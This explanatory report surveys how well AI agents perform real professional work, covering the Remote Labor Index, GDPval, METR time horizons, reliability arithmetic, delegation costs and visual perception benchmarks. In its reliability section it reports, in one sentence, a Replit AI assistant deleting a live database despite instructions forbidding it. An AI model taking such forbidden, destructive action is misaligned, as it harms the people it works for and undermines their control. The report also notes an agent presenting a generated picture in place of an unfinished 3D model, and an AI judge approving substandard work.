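The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an AI can produce work that a client would pay for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare it with a paid professional's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

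When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

Some of this rise came from better software around the models. The July agents could click and type in more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it judged it acceptable or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. A client wouldn't care where the improvement came from, and $150 is still far less than $580. But the earlier models would probably have scored higher with the same help, so the models themselves improved by less than the sixfold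 increase suggests.

Many of the failures look good at first. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, which a jeweller would notice. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a set of rough, untextured shapes. The evaluators would not have accepted Fable 5's work on the ring, the bathroom or an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Current models also can't reliably transcribe music or play-test a fast video game, though they can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

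The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It tuned the judge to match human decisions on older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.25% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress. But if a firm used such a judge to approve GPT-5.5's work, at least 65% of the approved projects would fall short of a professional's standard.

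The time-horizon method doesn't work here either, because models did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer, and if anything did slightly better. The Center for AI Safety therefore reports only the automation rate.

The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% took less than eight months. If the odds of success kept improving at the same pace, the best system would match professionals on half the projects in early 2027. That extrapolation uses only two data points, measured with different software, and the remaining projects may be harder. The index leans heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D work, which most knowledge workers never do. A system that scores low on it could still score much higher on ordinary office documents.

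GPT-5.2 scored much higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the RLI. For GDPval, experienced professionals in the occupations chosen by Patwardhan and colleagues (see Section 1) supplied assignments based on their own work, along with the reference files needed to complete them. Other experts then compared the AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals in about 71% of comparisons, while the same model scored 2.5% on the RLI.

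Both figures are based on human judgments and count a tie with a professional as a success, so the difference must come mainly from the work itself. A GDPval assignment is typically about a day's work, with a precise request and a familiar kind of file to produce. An RLI project is usually a larger commission, often for a visual product built in specialist software. Most office work probably resembles GDPval assignments more than RLI projects such as a 3D engagement ring. But GDPval leaves out the parts of office jobs that don't arrive as a neat assignment, such as finding out what a client wants, and it doesn't test how AI systems handle objections to a first draft.

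GDPval also has an automated grader. The Center for AI Safety reports that this grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. The gap is small compared with the RLI judge's errors, perhaps because an AI can read a memo more easily than it can inspect a 3D model.

The MIT study by Mertens, Thompson and colleagues covers the widest range of jobs but sets a lower standard. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the official US occupational database and asked people who did those jobs to rate the AI's work. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, they estimated that models succeeded about 50% of the time in the spring of 2024 and about 65% by the summer of 2025. They project success rates of 80% to 95% on most text tasks by 2029 if recent trends continue. If the odds of success kept growing as they did between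 2024 and 2025, the rate would be about 91% in early 2029, within the projected range.

Work counts as a success in this study if its quality is minimally sufficient, even if it is worse than a professional's, so success doesn't mean "better than most people". Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success, or similar success at higher quality, to take several more years. Their finding that success improved gradually on tasks of all lengths may matter more than the date. They saw little sign of AI suddenly mastering one group of tasks after another. If that continues, an accountant would see AI get slightly better at every part of the job each year, rather than take over the job in a single year.

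### Work that a program cannot check

These measures disagree mostly because they differ in three ways: whether the result is easy to check, whether the AI has the information it needs, and whether the work is a single project or a job that someone gets better at over months.

Easy checking matters because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. For code or mathematics, a program can decide which attempts succeeded, so the model can practise on millions of problems. Choosing a research topic is harder to train this way, since it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good, and experts may still disagree. Benchmarks have the same bias towards easily checked tasks, because researchers prefer to test what a program can mark.

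METR's November update provides the best direct evidence on this difference. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

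Designing an evaluation is a fair example of expert judgement. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, know what others have tried and anticipate how a model might score well without having the ability being tested. An auditor uses similar judgement to decide which of a client's accounts to be suspicious of. Models that fail at designing evaluations can finish a week of well-specified software work, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to explain the failure.

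The evidence is still thin. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its staff were judging designs in their own speciality, where they may be unusually hard to please. The result means less if they would also rarely accept a design from a competent human newcomer. A finding of "none useful" also doesn't show whether the models are nearly good enough or far from it.

Two of METR's tests of individual models fit the same pattern. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but that on a more open-ended research task it had made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

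### Missing context

Benchmarks usually supply all the information the AI needs, but real assignments depend on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and knowledge of how the existing system works. An accountant told to "do the Henderson return the same way as last year" may need to know that last year's return treated a loan unusually, that Henderson dislikes phone calls, and that a partner promised a lower fee.

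In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published two months later, measured agents on tasks that its employees had actually assigned. Without human help, the agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

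These two claims conflict less than they seem to. The September announcement described what agents can do when a researcher has defined the task well, while the November figure measured how often they succeed on whatever tasks researchers give them. An employer deciding whether to hire fewer people would care more about the November figure.

Results also varied sharply by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. The second figure is hard to explain by ease of checking alone, because programmers can test code. One plausible explanation is that the software a large company uses to run its models is complicated and private, so agents know much less about it than the engineers who built it.

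In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam (2026) uses the same OpenAI data, along with figures from Google, to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. According to Faisal's summary of Naam's calculation, time horizons at 80% success on real tasks were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models at the same success rate, based on METR's chart, were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

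The direction of this result is convincing, but the exact ratios are less reliable. METR hadn't measured these models directly, so Naam inferred their horizons from another index of AI ability. A horizon at 80% success is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of a company's requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent can fail only about 6% of the rest before it drops below 80%, and its measured horizon may shrink to a few minutes. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to the argument.

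A rough comparison at a 50% success rate gives a smaller gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded on slightly under half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their horizon was roughly that long. METR's figure of a working week is ten to twenty times longer. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach a week 12 to 16 months after horizons on METR's tasks did. With Naam's ratios, the delay would be 18 or 19 months. Either delay is long enough to affect a company's plans, but short compared with the decades between the forecasts in the previous section.

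The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of equal growth. Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled from June. If that continued, the delay would grow every month.

Four months of data is too little to settle the question, and the slow growth may have another cause. Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, as OpenAI observed among its own staff. A three-hour task assigned in October may therefore have been harder than a three-hour task assigned in June. If so, agents could have been improving quickly while their success rate on assigned work barely changed.

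### Learning a job

None of these tests lasts long enough to measure whether an AI system improves at a job the way people do. An RLI agent has at most a day for each project, and the projects are unrelated. An employee who handles the same client for three years learns which figures tend to be wrong, whom to ask about them and which mistakes have annoyed the client. Models normally can't learn this way, which is why GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories.

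This omission makes AI look better than it would in a permanent job. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work, because it measures task length by how long the work takes people who are new to the project. An AI at an accounting firm would compete with staff who already know the clients.

Written records can make up for part of this. A firm can give an agent the client's old returns, emails and meeting notes, and the agent can read all of them before starting, which few new employees would do. Agents can also write notes for themselves. How well this works depends on how much of an employee's knowledge is written down. It should work better for tax preparation, where past returns document most decisions, than for managing a team, where much of what matters is never recorded. Existing benchmarks can't measure the remaining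 disadvantage. It would be useful to give an agent and a new employee the same clients for six months, then compare their work in the sixth month.

### Whether the gap is closing

AI is clearly improving at judgement-heavy work. A year before METR's November update, models' performance on the evaluation-design task was "clearly below the bar". Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. This is hard to reconcile fully with the verdict that no design was useful. Most likely, the best designs now meet a minimum standard but aren't good enough for METR's staff to spend time on. On the RLI, where human evaluators also make the final judgement, the best score rose about sixfold in less than eight months.

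There is much less evidence that AI's judgement is catching up with its performance on checkable work. Horizons on software tasks have been doubling every few months, while the OpenAI data suggest that success on real assignments has improved more slowly, so the gap between the two can grow even as both improve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify, which is a good reason to distrust any precise date for when AI will have an experienced accountant's judgement.

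## Reliability and the cost of rare failures

A 50% time horizon is useful for comparing models, but no accounting firm could send its clients tax returns that had an even chance of being wrong. Even if the average success rate were much higher, the firm might still need its accountants. That depends partly on the system's reliability, which is how consistently and predictably it succeeds, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Suppose two systems each get 90% of returns right. The more reliable one fails on exactly those returns that include foreign income, so the firm can give them to a person and leave the rest to the system. The other fails on a random tenth, so somebody has to check every return.

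Failures also differ in severity, but an average success rate counts them all equally. Putting a file in the wrong folder wastes a few seconds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a more serious case, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### How small errors add up

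Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *q*, the whole task succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to be about 99.99% reliable per step, or make one error in 10,000 steps.

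This calculation exaggerates the problem when agents can repair their mistakes. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again. If it finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. In the extreme case, an agent with a 1% error rate per step might misunderstand one request in a hundred, fail every step of that task, and make no mistakes on the other 99. It would then complete 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. Real agents fall between these two cases. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks close to its time horizon, described earlier, would be very unlikely if its errors were independent.

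### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

METR's data show how success falls with task length once agents have had the chance to repair their mistakes. In a modelling note from March 2026, METR gives the curve it fits to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Putting the two parts together gives *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), and solving for *t* gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

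*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 50% success, the bracket equals 1, so *t* equals *h*. For 80%, it equals 1/4, so a model's 50% and 80% horizons determine β. On METR's chart, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had horizons of about 17.4 hours for 50% and 3.1 hours for 80%, which makes β equal to ln 4 / ln(17.4/3.1), or about 0.80. For 99% success, the bracket equals 1/99 and the horizon is about 3.4 minutes, so a model with an even chance of completing a two-day task would be dependable, by this standard, only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

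*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes an alternative model that gives a longer 99% horizon. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person, so the 50% horizon is like the half-life of a radioactive atom. One reason to expect this, given in Forethought's web version of the paper, is that a task may consist of a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. Under this model, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the horizon for success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). The 99% horizon is therefore about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about 15 minutes for Mythos Preview.

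In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data, which found that every model became less likely to fail as a task went on. Assuming a constant rate therefore underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. The figures for Mythos Preview fit this pattern: its 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, but would be 5.6 hours if its failure rate were constant.

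One explanation is that the tasks vary in kind and agents fail quickly at the kinds they can't do, so the attempts still running after an hour are mostly on work they can do. If that is the main cause, a firm could get much better results than a 3.4-minute horizon suggests by giving agents only the kinds of work they have done reliably.

The reanalysis used a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last. It fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, but Ord reports that it makes the 99% horizon a twentieth as long. For Mythos Preview, that ratio would give a 99% horizon of about ten seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve, but concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

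### Turning reliability into delay

If horizons at every success rate double at the same pace, the 99% horizon follows the 50% horizon with a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / required horizon)

Under METR's curve, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about 304 times its 99% horizon. That gap is 8.2 doublings, or about 30 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

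| Success required | Horizon, METR's curve | Delay | Horizon, constant failure rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 9 months | 5.6 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 68 minutes | 14 months | 2.6 hours | 10 months |
| 95% | 27 minutes | 19 months | 77 minutes | 14 months |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes | 30 months | 15 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 45 months | 90 seconds | 34 months |

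If the recent trend continued, models would reach 50% success in mid-2027 on software tasks that take a person a working month. Under METR's curve, they would reach 99% success on the same tasks around the start of 2030, and 99.9% 15 months after that.

The delay before systems become dependable depends heavily on the pace of progress, and it would be longer if progress slowed. At the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, the 99% horizon would be almost five years behind the 50% horizon.

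The assumption that the horizons grow together has some support. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates. Ord notes that the shape of the Weibull curve has barely changed between generations of models, and that progress has come from a lower failure rate throughout the task. Some errors in the human times also cancel out. If every task took people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, both horizons would be 2.3 times as long and the delay wouldn't change.

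### Why nobody has measured the 99% horizon

All the 99% figures above are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If the automatic marking is wrong on one task in a hundred, a perfect agent will score 99%.

Demonstrating high reliability also takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on some kind of work, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. METR's six runs per task are far too few, since even six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

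The choice of curve affects the estimated horizon even at 80% reliability. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon were 6.2 hours and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 99% horizon would be about 34 minutes and the delay would be about 18 months.

METR's curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks because it assumes that a strong model almost never fails them. Models occasionally do, and those few failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's results, its headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

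METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a slope to each model. Nguyen and Fithian found the same. Under the formula above, METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds with the model's own slope, which corresponds to a delay of 40 months. With the shared slope, the horizon is about two minutes and the delay is 29 months. The shared slope looks like the better basis for an estimate, and it gives almost the same delay as the Mythos Preview figures.

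Errors in the recorded times that tasks take people make agents look less reliable than they are. If METR records a three-hour task as taking 20 minutes, an agent that fails it appears to have failed an easy task. METR roughly estimates that correcting these errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

The 3.4-minute horizon also lies inside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about two and 30 minutes. A small change in a model's success rate could therefore move its 99% horizon from one end of that stretch to the other, a factor of 15, which is equivalent to 14 months of progress.

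The starting figure for Mythos Preview is also weak, because it exceeds 16 hours, the level at which METR considers its older task set unreliable. A reasonable central estimate for the delay to 99% is about two and a half years, but the data are compatible with anything from a year and a half to nearly four years.

### Whether agents are becoming more dependable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured reliability more directly. They took their definitions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long held that measuring average performance is not enough. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with an agent that can change bookings and issue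 refunds. The researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

| Aspect of reliability | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the actions taken and the cost | Low for all models; smaller models often matched or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed details such as date formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats; some still stumbled over rewording |
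| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task and compared this with the result | Average confidence became more accurate; telling good answers from bad ones improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check, and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

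The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the rest. They found that over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Reliability has improved little in later models. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all noticeably more accurate than the models before them. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The Princeton group also fixed some faults in its tests. For example, agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers online, and missing software had made them fail every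 task that involved an Excel file. The tracker does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

These results seem to conflict with the horizon data, which suggest that dependable performance improves along with average performance. Part of the disagreement comes from how Rabanser and colleagues score consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share *p̂* of its attempts at a task, it scores (2*p̂* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds three times out of five has improved, but its consistency score on that task has fallen from 1 to 0.04. On the tracker, the least accurate agent, which gets 17% of tasks right, has more consistent outcomes than ten of the other 14. A reliability score can therefore stay flat even when agents make far fewer mistakes.

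Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from that. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are.

Their result on confidence is harder to explain away. For every pair of one success and one failure, they checked whether the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker gets 80% of tasks right but scored only 0.54 on this measure, and the best score among the 15 agents was 0.75. An accounting firm that wanted to check only the tax returns most likely to be wrong would get almost no help from the most accurate agent's confidence.

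### When delegation pays

How reliable an agent has to be depends on what its mistakes cost and how cheaply someone can find them. Delegating a task pays when

saving > cost of checking + (error rate × share of errors missed × cost of a missed error)

As a made-up example, suppose an accountant takes four hours to prepare a company's tax return at $50 an hour, and an AI agent does it for $5, saving $195. The agent makes a serious mistake in one return out of 20, and a mistake that reaches the client costs the firm $5,000 on average.

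If nobody checks the returns, the expected cost of errors is 5% of $5,000, or $250 per return, so the firm loses money by delegating. If an accountant spends an hour on each return and finds 80% of the mistakes, checking costs $50 and the remaining errors cost another $50 on average, for a total of $100. The firm then saves $95 per return by delegating, leaving aside the small cost of fixing the mistakes the accountant finds.

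The agent is far too unreliable to work alone, but the firm needs only a quarter as many accountant hours per return. Neither fact could have been inferred from the error rate alone.

The conclusion depends on checking being much quicker than doing the work. If a proper check took three hours, it would cost $150, and with the $50 of missed errors the total would be $200, so delegation would no longer save money. Checking a return against the client's documents may well be quick. Checking a piece of legal research could mean reading most of the same cases again, and a reviewer who skips this may miss a great deal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report that Deloitte Australia delivered to the government without catching references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court.

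A fair comparison has to count people's mistakes too. If the accountant working alone makes the same $5,000 mistake in one return out of 50, each return costs on average $200 for the work plus $100 for mistakes, or $300. The unchecked agent's return costs $255, so the agent would be cheaper even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. The firm's clients might see it differently, and the firm would still do better by checking the agent's work.

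A 99% standard may also be higher than people achieve. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Ord reports that in METR's data, the gap in length between tasks usually completed and tasks almost always completed was larger for human professionals than for AI agents. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. This comparison partly reflects contractors who gave up on unfamiliar tasks, so it probably makes people look less dependable than they are in their own jobs. Employees also ask questions when unsure, which prevents some mistakes.

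Having AI do the checking could also reduce its cost. If a second agent found 90% of the errors in the tax returns, the error rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and a third agent could reduce it to 0.05%. But this works only if the agents make different mistakes. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If half of the errors came from a shared misreading of the tax rules, adding more copies would never get the error rate below 2.5%. Using models from different companies should help, as should giving the checker information that the first agent didn't have. But AI checkers may still be too lenient. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index approved about three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

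Many tasks also tolerate failure. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers adopted AI coding assistants widely despite their errors, because a programmer reviews each suggestion before it takes effect. Where a program can test the result, an agent can try again after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, an agent will succeed at least once in five attempts 99% of the time, but on all five only 8% of the time. Such an agent works well for writing code that has a good set of tests, but it is too unreliable to issue refunds, because the first attempt takes effect.

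The formula also gives the error rate below which a firm should stop checking. In the tax example, a check costs $50 and finds 80% of errors, which cost $5,000 each if missed, so the threshold is $50 / (0.8 × $5,000), or 1.25%. If each missed error cost $500, the threshold would be 12.5%, and the agent could already work alone. If each cost $500,000, the threshold would be about one error in 8,000 returns.

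Under METR's curve, with the slope for Mythos Preview, each doubling of the 50% horizon divides the odds of failure on a given task by about 1.7. At 3.6 months per doubling, the agent's error rate would fall from 5% to 1.25% in about nine months. Reaching one error in 8,000 would take more than three years, and that figure relies on a part of the curve that nobody has tested.

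## Seeing screens, documents and drawings

Some of an agent's mistakes come from misreading a screen, document or drawing rather than from poor reasoning. An accountant handling an expense claim has to find the total on a crumpled receipt, match it to a line on a bank's website and type it into the right box of an old reimbursement portal. A civil engineer reads dimensions off a site plan and checks a 3D model against them. Both also attend meetings where they have to see what a colleague is pointing at on a slide when he says "move that one". A system that can't do these things can't do the whole job, even if it knows a lot about tax or engineering.

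### How a model takes in an image

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then passes the sequence through many layers of calculation that combine information from different vectors. Models that accept images usually turn those into vectors too, though companies publish few details of their newest models.

The system first shrinks the image if it exceeds a size limit, then cuts it into small squares called patches. A patch 28 pixels across holds 2,352 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The model compresses these into one vector and adds information about the patch's position. Further layers combine the patches, which lets the model recognise a letter that falls across two of them. The model then processes the image vectors together with the word vectors. A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes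 about 2,700 vectors.

Shrinking the image loses fine detail. A scan of a large (A1) engineering drawing at 300 dots per inch is about 9,900 pixels wide. If the system shrinks it to 2,000, a digit 2.5 mm high goes from 30 pixels tall to six, and a 3 starts to look like an 8. The model can crop and enlarge one part of the drawing instead, but then it has to keep track of how the parts fit together.

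Where to click is harder for a model to learn than what to type. *SpiritSight Agent* (2025), which describes a system that operates software by sight, explains that the text to type usually follows from the agent's instructions, whereas the place to click has to come from the image. Large images make this harder because many systems cut them into tiles, and a model can confuse the same position in different tiles. Small errors in position also matter, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions agents that identify the right button but still miss it.

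Counting is difficult for a related reason. Forty identical bolts produce many nearly identical vectors, and the model has to count each bolt exactly once without being able to point at them to keep track, as a person would.

Most agents see the screen as a series of still pictures, so they can miss changes over time. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes a travel website with a moving pop-up advertisement that a person would close without thinking. An agent takes a screenshot and finds the close button, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved.

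### What models can now see

Khoja and Hiscott compare the vision of older models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second and can name the objects in it but can't count them or imagine them rotated. The comparison was fair in 2024, but for most office software it is now badly out of date.

The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes each, and people complete 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best specialised agent at 90.2%. Fable 5 worked from screenshots alone, without code or the hidden text descriptions that programs provide for screen readers.

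OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and two people checked each one by completing it before it was added. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and scored 54.8% with partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 later completed 41.7% and scored 77.9% with partial credit, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, although Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, so not all of the increase is real progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% with partial credit on a subset of the tasks, at about 40 minutes per task.

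Poor visual perception explains only some of the failures. In XLANG Lab's June results, GPT-5.5 did about as well on the 45 tasks that need visual precision (51.2% partial credit) as it did overall (49.5%), while Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on them (43.9%, against about 49% overall). XLANG Lab found that agents more often dropped an instruction, missed a message that arrived midway through a task or didn't check their work.

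Perception mattered more on tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the five models tested and only 11% were easy. XLANG Lab attributes this to moving screens and to work that has to be checked by eye.

Models have improved fastest at finding items on a crowded screen. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and Lin, 2025) tests this with screenshots from professional programs, such as the mechanical engineering programs SolidWorks and Inventor and the statistics package Stata. A model gets an instruction and has to point to the right item. The best model scored 18.9% when the test came out, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 92.7%. The remaining misses matter less than they might, because the targets are unusually difficult and an agent can normally see from the next screenshot that it missed.

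AI models were still clearly worse than people at basic visual reasoning in autumn 2025. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning on which people averaged 88.9%. If the odds of a correct answer kept growing at the same rate, models would match the average person around December 2026, but this projection is weak because it is based on only two scores.

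Models seemed to have trouble seeing the problem rather than solving it. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they read descriptions of the puzzles instead of seeing them, and those higher scores beat most people's. Enlarging the puzzles in a benchmark called ARC-AGI also made models do much worse, although the logic stayed the same. Astra now scores 98.5% on the first version of that benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar interactive environments, it was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the 99.9% score came from OpenAI's own software setup and that the model scored 62.7% on a neutral one.

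Some spatial tasks remain hard. Blueprint-Bench 2 tests how well models can work out a floor plan from photographs. Fable 5, the best of the four models CodingFleet lists, scored only 38.6%.

Models now read charts better than most people. According to jc-aiwiki, Fable 5 correctly answered 88.9% of the questions in CharXiv, a test based on charts from scientific papers, and 93.5% with tools. People scored 80.5% in the original 2024 study. Models have also improved quickly at reading drawings with strict conventions. Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design (CAD), up from 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of reading printed string quartets, where the height of a dot on the page determines the note, Astra scored 0.84 out of 1, up from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

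Long professional documents are a more realistic test, and the results depend heavily on how strict the marking is. Agentpedia reports that Fable 5 scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of dense documents. According to a comment on Hacker News' *System Card*, this score counts only the tasks on which the model met every criterion. With tools, the same underlying model met 87.6% of the criteria on average. The two figures would be roughly consistent if each task had nine criteria and the errors were independent. An accountant relying on such a model would find at least one mistake in most documents, but few in any one of them.

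Video is where models are weakest. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the top-ranked model accepts only text and images, up to a million tokens (the units of input a model processes). That limit allows about 370 frames at full-screen resolution, or one every ten seconds of an hour-long meeting, with no room for anything else. More frames would fit if they were smaller, but the numbers on the slides would blur. Models that accept video usually sample frames too. A transcript covers most of what matters in an ordinary meeting, but not in an animation.

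Khoja and Hiscott also describe IntPhys 2, a test in which a model watches a video and judges whether its events are physically possible. In October 2025, the best models did only slightly better than chance. That result is more than a year old, and IntPhys 2 doesn't test whether a model can follow an hour of film. But *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers* (Zieminski, 2026) found in November that the newest Claude model still couldn't watch motion and needed a strip of still frames to review an animation.

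### Giving the AI the file instead of a picture

An agent often doesn't need to look at the screen. It can read the cells of a spreadsheet directly or use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. This avoids the problems of detail and position, because the agent receives the values as data and doesn't have to read them from an image.

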